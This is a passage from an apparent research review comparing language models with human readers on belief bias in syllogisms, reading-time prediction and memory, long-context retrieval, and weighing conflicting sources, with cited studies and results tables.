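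In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2026, first released December 2025), Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh tested 14 models. They measured bias as accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on arguments where the two conflict. The average bias was 10.8 points. It was highest, at 46.9, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and much lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.4) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.9). Two models had a negative bias.

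The low bias scores are convincing, because Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% of the arguments right and so had almost no room for bias. The high scores are not convincing, because half of the 160 arguments used made-up words like "blargs" and "zimons", and the study counted their conclusions as unbelievable. This put many more invalid arguments in the "agree" group than in the "conflict" group. By the study's counts, a model that answered "invalid" every time would get 64 of 82 right in the "agree" group and 20 of 78 in the "conflict" group, for a bias score of 52 points. The small Llama model did nearly that, since it recognised only 16% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B tended to accept too many arguments, and scored −13.7. The 10.8-point average mixes belief bias with these tendencies, so it is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

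Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures don't have this problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two of their models, both when they answered immediately and when they reasoned step by step first, alongside results from the largest of the 1983 experiments.

| Argument | People | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
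| Valid, believable | 86 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 62 | 61 | 93 | 61 | 93 |
| Invalid, believable | 34 | 68 | 87 | 91 | 99 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 87 | 98 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Content effect | 39 | 35 | 10 | 21 | under 2 |

When Qwen2.5-32B answers immediately, it shows nearly the same content effect as the students. The comparison is rough, because the students saw only a few forms of argument and the models saw all 64 combinations of premises. The students' worst error was accepting invalid arguments for conclusions they believed, whereas Qwen3-14B mostly avoided that error and instead rejected valid arguments for absurd conclusions. A single bias score would hide this difference and make Qwen3-14B look like a milder version of a human reader.

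Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effect in both models. Today's leading models routinely reason before they answer, so belief bias on textbook arguments is probably a small problem for them.

### Why a model might confuse "true" with "valid"

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Like Chen and colleagues in their study of false premises, they compared averages of a model's internal state, in this case for arguments it called valid and arguments it called invalid. The difference between the two averages gives a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They calculated a second direction, from "false" to "true", by having the model judge each conclusion without the rest of the argument.

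The two directions were similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 in the two models above (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For two control concepts, such as whether a request is harmless, similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the "true" direction to a model's internal state while it judged an argument could switch its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the "valid" direction could make it call a false statement true. Across ten models, those with more similar directions tended to show larger content effects. Adjusting the internal state to separate the two concepts reduced the bias and improved accuracy.

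The researchers sorted arguments by the model's own answers, which may partly explain why the directions for truth and validity were similar. A biased model is more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, so the average for its "valid" arguments partly reflects believability. This can't be the whole explanation, because the directions were still similar when the models reasoned step by step and the bias had almost gone. But that also means a model can represent truth and validity in similar ways and still tell them apart in its answers.

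### Removing the subject matter

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to content effects. Entrants had to build systems that judge whether an argument is valid regardless of how plausible it is. Some parts of the task added irrelevant premises, and some used up to 12 languages, including Swahili and Telugu.

Many of the entries removed the arguments' content. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced real-world terms with abstract placeholders when training a small model, which then got 96.3% of the English arguments right. In *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) reduced each argument to its form, looked that form up in a table of the 24 that traditional logic accepts, and earned a perfect score.

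Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had a small Qwen model translate each sentence into logical notation, then used a theorem prover to judge the arguments. The model translated well enough for this method to reach 96% accuracy, with a content effect of 2.3 points. The model was worse at judging the arguments itself. It was 84% accurate with a content effect of 14.7 points when it judged the original arguments, and 79% accurate with an effect of 20.2 points when it judged the logical notation.

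The competition's ranking was less reliable than it looked. Each system's score was its accuracy divided by a penalty that grew with its content effect, but the English test had only 191 arguments, about 48 of each kind. By chance alone, an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would average a measured content effect of about 2.3 points, enough to cut its score to less than half of a perfect system's. Kartáč and colleagues found that only four entries in that part of the task had a content effect too large to be explained by chance.

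They also found mistakes in the answer key for the training data. The key marked one valid argument as invalid. Its premises were "every bird is an animal" and "every animal is flightless", and its conclusion was that no bird can fly. Belief bias would produce this mistake, though nothing shows that it was the cause.

### In defence of going by belief

A reader can use the table of 24 forms to judge correctly whether an argument about cigarettes is valid without knowing anything about cigarettes. Outside a logic test, however, the premises may be false, and what the reader knows about the conclusion is evidence about whether to trust the premises.

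Take an example from Poddar and colleagues: all mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk. The argument is valid, so in every situation where both premises are true, the conclusion is true as well. It follows that

$$P(\text{both premises}) \le P(\text{conclusion})$$

A reader who thinks there is at most a 1% chance that whales walk can't consistently assign more than a 1% chance to both premises being true. The reader is nearly certain that whales are mammals, so almost all of the doubt must fall on "all mammals walk". A careful reader should refuse to believe the conclusion and question a premise instead.

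Evans later took up a view of this kind. In *Human Reasoning*, Over and Evans describe ordinary reasoning as mostly drawing probable conclusions from degrees of belief, and often revising those degrees. Some experimental evidence supports this. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* reports that for most of the arguments tested, people's judgements fitted the laws of probability more often than chance, whether or not the premises were believable. When people went wrong, they were mostly underconfident in arguments with unbelievable premises.

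The defence works well for people who reject valid arguments with absurd conclusions, but badly for the other half of belief bias, which is accepting invalid arguments because their conclusions are believable. Someone who accepts "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is right to believe it, but they believed it before they read the premises, and the argument gives them little or no reason to be more confident. If they count it as proof, they will be surer than they should be, and may repeat the bad argument to someone who doesn't share the belief. People made the most errors on invalid arguments with believable conclusions in all three of the 1983 experiments.

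### "Does this follow?" and "should I believe this?"

The defence would excuse the students if they had been asked what to believe, so the wording of each experiment matters.

| Study | What people or models had to judge |
|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Whether the conclusion follows if the passage is true |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Whether the argument is valid (in the task with syllogisms) |
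| Eisape and colleagues | Which conclusion follows, if any |
| Poddar and colleagues | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Whether the argument is valid and, separately, whether the conclusion is true |
| SemEval | Whether the argument is valid, regardless of plausibility |

The question in all of these was whether a conclusion follows, and belief is irrelevant to that. The students' answers were wrong even if the habit behind them is a good one. Some philosophers and psychologists would reply that people interpret such questions in their own way, an objection that *Reason and Rationality* discusses. But the instructions in the third experiment left little room for another interpretation, and the students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

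Confusing validity with plausibility can also make models look worse than they are. Poddar and colleagues scored the same answers a second time, by whether models called arguments with believable conclusions "correct" and rejected the rest. The average was 56%, and they conclude that models struggle to judge plausibility, but their prompt never asked about plausibility. A perfect logician would have scored 51% on this measure, because logic and belief agree in 82 of the 160 arguments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.7%.

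There is less research on what models should believe. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence goes against it. Confirmation bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, although extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. A model can therefore show almost no belief bias on textbook arguments and still keep a conclusion it should give up.

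A user who pastes in an argument and asks whether it is "any good" may be asking whether the conclusion follows from the premises or whether it is true, and a model should answer both questions. Suppose the argument is that everything natural is safe and arsenic is natural, so arsenic is safe. The model should reply that the conclusion follows, but that the first premise must be false because arsenic is poisonous. A theorem prover would check only whether the conclusion follows, and many people would skip that check. For the argument about addictive things, the model should agree with the conclusion and explain that the premises don't establish it.

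Developers can test for this by keeping the argument fixed and changing the question. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) does so with CounterLogic, a collection of 1,800 arguments, each labeled separately for validity and for agreement with the facts. The model has a stored record of the validity question and must say whether the conclusion agrees with real-world knowledge. When the two labels differ, a model that reuses the earlier answer will be wrong.

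## Remembering a long text: where better models become less like readers

Judging a two-line argument about cigarettes takes little memory, but judging a contract or a novel takes more. By page 40, a person has forgotten the exact wording of page 2, while a language model still has access to every word if the text fits in its context window (the most text it can take in at once). Researchers have studied this difference mainly through reading times. Better language models used to predict these times more accurately, but many recent studies have found that they predict them less accurately.

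### Surprisal and reading times

People tend to slow down at words they did not expect. Surprisal, which also appeared in the research on garden-path sentences, measures how unexpected a word is to a model:

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here w_t is the word at position t, and P is the probability the model gives it after all the words before it. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) uses the opening "I purchased a", which might continue with "banana" or "cassowary". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "banana" a probability of 1 in 128 and "cassowary" about 1 in a million, so their surprisals are 7 bits and 20 bits. If each bit adds 3 milliseconds to reading time, "cassowary" should take 39 milliseconds longer to read than "banana".

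To test such predictions, researchers record how long people spend on each word, either by tracking their eyes or by having them press a key to reveal the next word. They then predict the times twice. The first prediction uses only simple facts such as the word's length and how common it is, and the second adds surprisal. The score is

$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprisal}} - LL_{\text{without}}$$

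where LL, the log-likelihood, measures how probable the recorded times are under each prediction. A higher score means that surprisal explains more of what the simple facts miss.

Surprisal does well on this test. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites research in which surprisal predicted reading times in eleven languages. It also cites an analysis of over 2.2 million English data points in which reading time rose in proportion to surprisal.

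### When better prediction began to hurt

According to Oh and Linzen, early studies consistently found that models that predicted the next word better also predicted reading times better. From around 2022, studies of more powerful models found the opposite. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, using data from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. The smallest model in each family had about 125 million parameters, and the largest model overall had 66 billion. In every family, the smallest model fitted the reading times best, and the fit got worse with each increase in size.

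More training data can have the same effect. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of contemporary size predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or parts of words), then diverged from human expectations. Oh and Linzen estimate that an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion.

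The reversal also depends on what people are reading, so results from one set of texts can't show that bigger models are always less like readers. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained Chinese models of five sizes on the same text. For a detective novel, surprisal from the largest model improved the prediction of total reading time more than twice as much as surprisal from the smallest. For encyclopedia-style passages, it improved the prediction only about a quarter as much as the smallest model's surprisal did.

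### Memory of the training text

Oh and Linzen think models have become superhuman at predicting words, for two reasons. The first is that they remember so much of their training text. For example, the next word after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" is "Tupelo", which many readers don't know or have forgotten. A model that has stored this fact gives "Tupelo" a high probability, and so predicts that readers will pass over it quickly.

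The errors Oh and Schuler reported in 2022 fit this explanation. Larger models increasingly underestimated the time people spend on proper names. People take longer to read a name like "Elvis Presley" than "a singer", apparently because the name brings so much to mind, but a model can easily predict "Presley" after "Elvis". Other nouns and adjectives showed a similar pattern. The largest models' average surprisal for them was typically more than 2 bits lower than the smallest models', which corresponds to more than four times the probability.

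Readers also differ in what they know, and a model can know too little or too much to match an expert reader. Oh and Linzen cite research in which training models on some biology and physics textbooks improved their predictions of how specialists read, but training them on too much of this material made the predictions worse.

### Memory of the earlier words

The second reason is that models have near-perfect access to earlier words in the text. If a story mentions onions twice, thousands of words apart, a model can use the first mention to predict the second, but a person may have forgotten the first by then.

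In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people short extracts from spoken stories, one word at a time, two to four times in a row. About every 13 words, participants guessed the next word. On the first showing of one passage, people and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, largely guessed the same words correctly (a correlation of 0.87). The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second showing and 0.05 on the third. People improved a little each time, whereas GPT-2 was almost perfect after seeing the passage once.

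Vaidya and colleagues traced this to attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. People have no such mechanism for recalling a passage word for word.

This is strong evidence that GPT-2 and people remember text differently, but ordinary texts rarely repeat whole passages. Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their two causes preliminary, because most reading-time studies use ordinary texts not designed to test either kind of memory. They propose experiments in which researchers would ask readers which facts they already knew, or vary the distance between two mentions of the same item.

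### Making models forget

If models remember too much to read like people, taking away some of their context should make them more human-like. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, tested this by deleting all but the last few words before each prediction. The table shows how much surprisal helped predict how long people's eyes stayed on a word, measured as ΔLL per data point, multiplied by 1,000.

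| Model | All earlier words in the sentence | Last 9 | Last 4 | Last 2 | Last 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (English) | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| GPT-2 Small (English) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Small older-style network (English) | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Medium GPT-2-type model (Japanese) | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 10.0 |

The best context length was usually a single preceding word. The largest English model gained the most from losing its context, while the smallest gained almost nothing. But people don't understand a sentence by remembering only one word of it. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that eye movements may reflect only the shallow, local part of reading.

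Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, give a reason to take that explanation seriously. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to start preparing the next eye movement well before then, so it may not have time to combine the word with everything that came before. Michaelov and Levy found that reading times follow simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it comes after the previous one. Models fitted reading times best at roughly the stage of training when their predictions were closest to these statistics. If this is right, the reversal partly reflects what eye-tracking measures, and a model can match reading times without understanding the text as the reader does.

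### Readers remember who the story is about

Kuribayashi and colleagues gave models at most the current sentence as context. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) extended the context to as many as 1,023 tokens and found that fit often followed a U-shaped curve as context grew. Fit tended to peak first at 2 to 4 tokens, then dip, and begin to rise again after about 20. It was best overall at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens. The earlier result was therefore right about short contexts but covered only the left side of the curve.

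Kajikawa and colleagues suspected that distant context helps because readers keep track of people and things. After "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl", most readers know that the girl is Sue. To test this, the researchers replaced repeated references with pronouns in the context they gave the models. In one passage, "the tall buffalo hunter" and another character both became "he", so it was no longer clear who was who. The replacements reduced surprisal's contribution by 16.5% to 42.4%, depending on the data. Replacing a similar amount of text about things mentioned only once usually reduced it less.

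The test can't show that people and models keep track of characters in the same way, and the passages in one collection were so short that they offered little to test. But it is good evidence that a human-like reader shouldn't forget everything before the last few words. People forget the wording of a page much faster than they forget who is in the story, while a model keeps both if it has the full context and neither if it has only one word.

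### Forgetting can make a model worse and no more human

Cutting a model's context after training is different from training it with a poorer memory, which Thamma and Heilbron (2025) did in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*. They reduced the influence of earlier words according to their distance. With simple decay, the models became slightly worse at predicting the next word and made many spelling errors, because even the parts of a single word began to fade from memory.

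Adding a short buffer that kept the last three to seven words intact reversed this effect. The models became slightly better at predicting words than models with perfect memory, and scored 1 to 2.3 percentage points higher on a grammar test. But they became worse at predicting human reading times, even though their memory was more human-like.

Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, compared several ways of limiting a model's memory across six collections of reading times. None fit significantly better than an ordinary model, and restricting attention to the last few tokens made the fit significantly worse. These results seem to conflict with those of Kuribayashi and colleagues, possibly because Bu, Yang and colleagues used very small models trained on comparatively little text. At that scale, better prediction still goes with a better fit to human reading. Forgetting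 may help only once a model predicts words too well, which would also explain why the largest English model in the table gained more than the smaller ones. This explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies trained a large modern model with human-like forgetting.

The memory that makes a language model unlike a person also helps it predict text. Vaidya and colleagues made GPT-2 more human-like on repeated passages by adding a bias towards recent words in one layer of the network, but its predictions of new text got worse. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, rose by about 10% to over 40%, depending on the layer.

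### Finding a clause and predicting confusion

Suppose page 2 of a tenancy agreement defines "the Relevant Period" as 21 days, and page 40 says that the tenant must object to a rent increase within the Relevant Period. A tenant who asks a model for the deadline needs the answer "21 days". A human reader may have forgotten the definition by page 40, but careful people correct this defect by turning back to page 2, and there is no reason to want the model to share it.

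Now suppose the landlord asks where tenants are likely to get confused. The best answer may be page 40, because tenants will have forgotten page 2 by then. A powerful model's surprisal would be a poor guide, since "the Relevant Period" has already appeared several times and is easy to predict. This task requires a model that reproduces human forgetting. A smaller model might do better, but surprisal shouldn't be the only measure of difficulty, because it also underestimates how much people reread garden-path sentences.

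The same company might reasonably want both kinds of model. A model's score for predicting reading times is not a reason to trust or distrust it to find deadlines correctly.

### Having every word and using the right one

A model can have an entire agreement in its context and still get the deadline wrong. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models usually did best when that document came first or last. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the right document, and 56.1% when given no documents. With 20 or 30 documents and the answer in the worst position, it did worse than with no documents.

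People recalling a list also tend to do best on the first and last items. These models were rather human-like in that respect, but the similarity would not help a tenant whose deadline is in the middle of the agreement.

Those models are now out of date. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that leading models, some with context windows approaching a million tokens, score almost perfectly on many tests of finding information by its content. Yet nearly all the models tested struggled to find items by *position*, even in very short lists, and did worse when counting from the end. A model might therefore easily find "the clause about pets" but fail to find "the second-to-last clause", which a person could point to.

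Finding a passage is also easier than reasoning with it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Cui (2026) found that some models still did much worse on reasoning tasks placed in the middle of a long context, while others were almost unaffected. Cui also examined 11 long-context tests and concluded that researchers routinely vary the answer's position when testing retrieval but rarely when testing reasoning. A good average score could therefore hide poor reasoning in the middle of a long context.

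Similar, competing text may be a bigger problem than length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026; a different Liu) hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of other text and asked for the code. With neutral filler, such as random words, one small Qwen model was right at least 96% of the time at every length from 8,000 tokens up. When the filler was sentences in the same form, giving codes for the river and other things, its accuracy fell to 11–21%.

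The explanation lies in how a model divides its attention. The share that goes to the right sentence is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

where s* is the score for the right sentence and the s_j are the scores for everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right sentence contributes 100 to this fraction. A thousand irrelevant words contributing 0.01 each add only 10, which leaves it with 91% of the attention. Four rival sentences contributing 100 each cut its share to 20%. In tests on five small models, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while length explained at most 8%.

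However, many of the "failures" were due to contradictions in the text. Every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one other code *for the river*, and nothing marked which was right, so even a perfect reader should have replied that the text gives several. In shorter contexts without such contradictions, the models were right at least 97% of the time, even when the text included codes for other things. The experiment is good evidence that neutral text does little harm to retrieval in small models, but weaker evidence that they overlook the right sentence when there is one.

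Other tasks can be more sensitive to length. The same Qwen model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 59.1% to 36.0% when about 4,000 tokens of blank space were added, though a few blank pages would hardly affect a person. Adding neutral text instead lowered the score by less than two points.

A useful test for the tenancy agreement would move the definition of "the Relevant Period" to different pages, add similar definitions that don't apply, and include a later amendment that changes 21 days to 28. With both numbers in its context, the model would have to work out which one is in force, or tell the tenant that the agreement doesn't make this clear.

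## Conflicting reports: which sources people and models believe

When reports from separate sources conflict, readers often have no definite way to tell which is right. Suppose a user asks whether a ferry runs on Sundays, and the model finds one website that lists a Sunday service and another that lists none. The model has to decide how far to believe each. By contrast, when a tenancy agreement conflicts with a later amendment, the dates usually settle which one is in force.

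### How much each source should count

Bayes' rule gives an answer if the reader knows how reliable the sources are. Suppose the first site gets such questions right 90% of the time and the second 60%, whether or not there is a ferry, and that the reader starts with no idea either way, so the prior odds are even. A 90% site is nine times as likely to list a Sunday service when there is one as when there isn't. The second site would wrongly list no service 40% of the time if the ferry ran, and rightly list none 60% of the time if it didn't. The odds that the ferry runs are therefore

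$$1 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 6$$

or 6 to 1. The weaker site still counts for something, since the odds would have been 9 to 1 without it.

Now suppose that three sites, each right 60% of the time, list no Sunday service. If they got their information independently, each one multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, which leaves 9 × (2/3)³, or about 2.7 to 1, in favor of a Sunday ferry. But if two of them copied the third without checking, the copies add no evidence and the odds stay at 6 to 1. A reader who counted websites would conclude in both cases that the ferry doesn't run on Sunday. It would take six independent 60% sites to outweigh the 90% one.

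Agreement among independent sources is stronger evidence when there are more possible wrong answers. Suppose a ferry leaves from one of four piers, and a mistaken site is equally likely to name any of the wrong ones. If a site that is right 90% of the time names one pier and a site that is right 60% of the time names another, the odds still favor the 90% site by 6 to 1. But if three independent 60% sites all name the same other pier, the odds now favor them by about 3.4 to 1, because three separate mistakes would rarely coincide.

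The order of the reports makes no difference, since multiplying the same numbers in another order gives the same result. But the numbers are hard to know, because websites don't publish their error rates and copied timetables rarely include their source.

### How people decide whom to believe

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, which means guarding against misinformation from others. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but also watch where the strangers are going, usually without noticing it.

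A reliable informant has to be competent and benevolent, meaning that they know the facts and intend to share them. In one example, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. This fits the formula, because if a dealer would call a print genuine whether or not it was, that claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however much the dealer knows about prints.

Judging each informant by topic and circumstance takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged strangers' trustworthiness from photographs. Judgements made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit. This shows that people form these impressions quickly, but it doesn't show that the impressions are accurate. People are also poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even with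 training.

Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate before, and four-year-olds expect an incompetent informant to be less reliable in future.

People also check more carefully when the answer matters to them. In experiments by Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements about the meanings of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by "true" or "false". Distracted participants tended to remember the false statements as true. When later researchers used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

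Some philosophers use when people actually believe what others tell them as a guide to when they *should*, arguing that a practice that includes some vigilance is probably reasonable. Baron's warning applies here, because we can't use a norm taken from a practice to find the mistakes in that practice. Bayes' rule supports preferring an informant with a good record, but there is much less support for trusting someone after seeing their face for a tenth of a second.

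*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies in which people gave advice less weight than their own opinions. People also formed views of their advisers quickly, and the uneven way they revised those views may make a good reputation easier to lose than to gain.

Readers are partly justified in giving a source's mistakes more weight than its correct reports. Suppose a reader doesn't know whether a source is right 90% or 60% of the time. A correct report favours the 90% theory by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. A mistake favours the 60% theory by 0.4/0.1, or 4 to 1, so it takes about three or four correct reports to offset one mistake.

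The low weight people give to advice is harder to defend. According to *Seeking advice*, it is the most consistent finding in research on how people revise their judgements, although averaging one's own estimate with other people's usually gives better results. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends it on the grounds that people bring to the laboratory habits from a world where too much trust can be very harmful. That may excuse some general caution, but it doesn't excuse ignoring the number of advisers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) note that people give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. This would be right if the eight had all copied one person, but eight independent opinions deserve more weight than two.

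### What changes a model's choice

The most detailed test of how models weigh sources is in *What Counts as Evidence?* (October 2026). Zhang, Jiang and Lu wrote 500 fictional scenarios and asked 13 models 48 questions about each, starting a new conversation for every question. In one scenario, a trusted record places a reference binder in either the upper or the lower cabinet at 10:00. Later reports describe where observers found it, and the model has to choose which cabinet the evidence better supports as the binder's location at 14:00.

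In the central comparison, two observers disagree. Seven of one observer's eight earlier reports had proved correct, but only four of the other's eight. The model has to identify the observer with the better record and, in a separate conversation, choose a cabinet. The researchers then exchange the two records, change nothing else, and ask again. If the first observer supports answer A and the second supports B, the effect of the swap is

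$$\Delta = P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{second has better record}) - P(\text{chooses B} \mid \text{first has better record})$$

A model that always sides with the better record scores 100 percentage points, and a model whose choices never change scores 0.

Other comparisons work the same way. One changes whether two reports come from separate observations or the same one. Another changes the time of the reported event. If a trusted record describes 10:00, a report about 8:00 is out of date, but a report about noon may contain new information. A third changes only the order of the text. Here a positive score means that the model favoured what came earlier, and a negative score means that it favoured what came later.

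The table shows results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios for the eight models that nearly always identified the better record. Every column after the first shows how far the model's choices shifted, in percentage points.

| Model | Identified better record | Records swapped | Separate observations | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
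| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 | 87 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | 25 | −2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | 68 | −14 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100% | 4 | 5 | 70 | −28 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 9 | 52 | −44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | 0 | 44 | −8 |

The other five were small models that often failed to identify the better record or to give a usable answer at all.

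A model can identify which source has been more accurate without using that information to choose an answer. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol were equally good at identifying the better observer, but swapping the observers' track records never changed Qwen3.8-27B's answer and always changed GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether the reports were independent and hardly at all to who had been right before. When the researchers added a trusted record for 14:00, all eight models chose the right answer at least 96% of the time, so a test containing only questions with clear answers would have missed these differences.

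GPT-6 Sol does respond to copying, despite its score of 1 for separate observations. In a more direct comparison, its choices shifted by 42 points depending on whether two messengers passed on one observation or two. The score of 1 comes from a part of the test where its choices already depended almost entirely on the observers' records, so little else could change them.

Near-perfect accuracy in identifying the better record overstates how well some models could report the records themselves. Qwen3.5-27B nearly always identified which observer had done better, but it gave both observers' exact scores correctly only about 55% of the time. It never identified equal records as equal.

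### Questions without a right answer

Zhang and colleagues gave the questions behind the swap column no official answer because the evidence doesn't settle them, so the column can't show that GPT-6 Sol, or any other model, did best. The reports describe noon, but the question is about 14:00, so the binder may have moved. The observers' evidence also shows only part of the binder's label, so it may be the wrong binder.

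The trusted record from 10:00 also affects the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes the upper cabinet 20 times as likely as the lower one before the reader sees the two reports. Taken at face value, an observer's record of seven out of eight multiplies the odds by 7 in favour of the cabinet they report, while four out of eight is no better than a coin toss and doesn't change the odds. If the better observer supports the upper cabinet, the odds in its favour rise to 140 to 1. If the better observer supports the lower cabinet, they fall to about 3 to 1. A sensible reader would choose the upper cabinet both times and score 0 on the swap, but should be much less confident the second time. The test recorded only choices, so a score of 0 doesn't prove that a model ignored the observers' records.

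The swap can still show what influences a model. Only the records change, so any consistent shift in the answers must come from them. There is no good reason for a better record to count against an observer.

A follow-up experiment also makes it less likely that two of the Qwen models had a sound reason for discounting the records. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before the final question, without adding new ones. The effect of the swap rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. A sound reason for discounting the records would still have applied after the models read them twice. The effect rose to about 65 points in both models when the researchers laid out the facts by source and added a general rule to consider past reliability and not count copies as independent. Part of that gain comes from the models following the rule. Qwen3.8-27B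 was not in this experiment, but in a smaller test its score stayed at 0 even after the researchers added the exact counts.

Some of the other comparisons do have a right answer, which is that choices should not change. A messenger who repeats the same observation adds no new information, yet repetition moved Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 17 points in one direction and GPT-6 Sol's by 23 points in the other. GPT-6 Sol may have treated the repetition as suspicious, but nothing in the set-up justified that.

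The researchers ran the Qwen models without step-by-step reasoning and the commercial models with their providers' usual settings, which may explain some of the gap between the two groups. Nobody gave the scenarios to people. Testing people would show whether they, who from the age of three notice how accurate a source is, score closer to GPT-6 Sol or to GPT-5.4.

### Evidence that comes first

The order of evidence should also have no influence, unless it carries information, as in a list ranked by quality. People don't meet this standard. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1992 review by Hogarth and Einhorn of how people can reach different conclusions from the same evidence when its order changes, sometimes favouring what came first and sometimes what came last.

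Models vary in the same way. In the binder test, Qwen3.5-27B strongly favoured later text, while InternVL3.5-14B, one of the small models left out of the table, favoured earlier text by 39 points.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) found a more uniform pattern in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. They built a collection of 5,781 sets of conflicting evidence and tested seven models on it. In some tasks, a good answer should include every item. For example, one set describes two men called Peter Cusack, a musician and a rugby league player, so the answer to "What is Peter Cusack known for?" should cover both.

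The researchers measured each item's influence by how much it raised the probability of the model's answer, averaged over different combinations of the other items. With sets like the one about Peter Cusack, the first item accounted for 69% of the total influence on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, compared with an even share of about a third. The bias was smaller for opposing opinions, at 35% against an even share of about 22%. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also relied more on earlier evidence, though the influence was spread more evenly across items than it was for Llama. Putting the items in random order did not remove the bias.

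The researchers had more success by changing Llama's internal state. They recorded its state as it read each item alone, averaged those states, and pushed its state towards the average while it wrote. Its answers became more balanced, and its accuracy on questions about what was true at a given date rose from 19.5% to 38.7%.

GPT-5 did best on the sets in this collection that contain planted misinformation, with 61.5% correct. However, a wrong answer on these sets doesn't necessarily show that the model weighed the evidence badly. One set pairs a true statement about a drug's effect on lung disease in mice with two false ones, written to match its style and with no sources attached. A reader without background knowledge would have no good way to choose between them.

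It isn't clear why the two studies found biases in different directions. One used a choice between two answers and the other mostly measured summaries, so the task may matter as much as the model. A developer can check for either bias by shuffling the documents and seeing whether the answer changes.

### References, tone and relevance

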